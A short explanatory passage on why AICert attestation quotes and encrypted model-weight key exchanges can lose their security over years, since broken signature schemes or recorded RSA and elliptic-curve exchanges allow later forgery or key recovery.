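A developer might need to keep an AICert quote for years, even after the machine that signed it is gone, to show which data went into a model. If someone later breaks the signature scheme, nobody will be able to distinguish that quote from a forgery made afterwards, unless an independent party recorded the quote's digest when it was signed. Encrypted weights face a similar risk, because an attacker who records a key broker sending a decryption key today could recover that key later if the exchange relied on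 RSA or elliptic curves.
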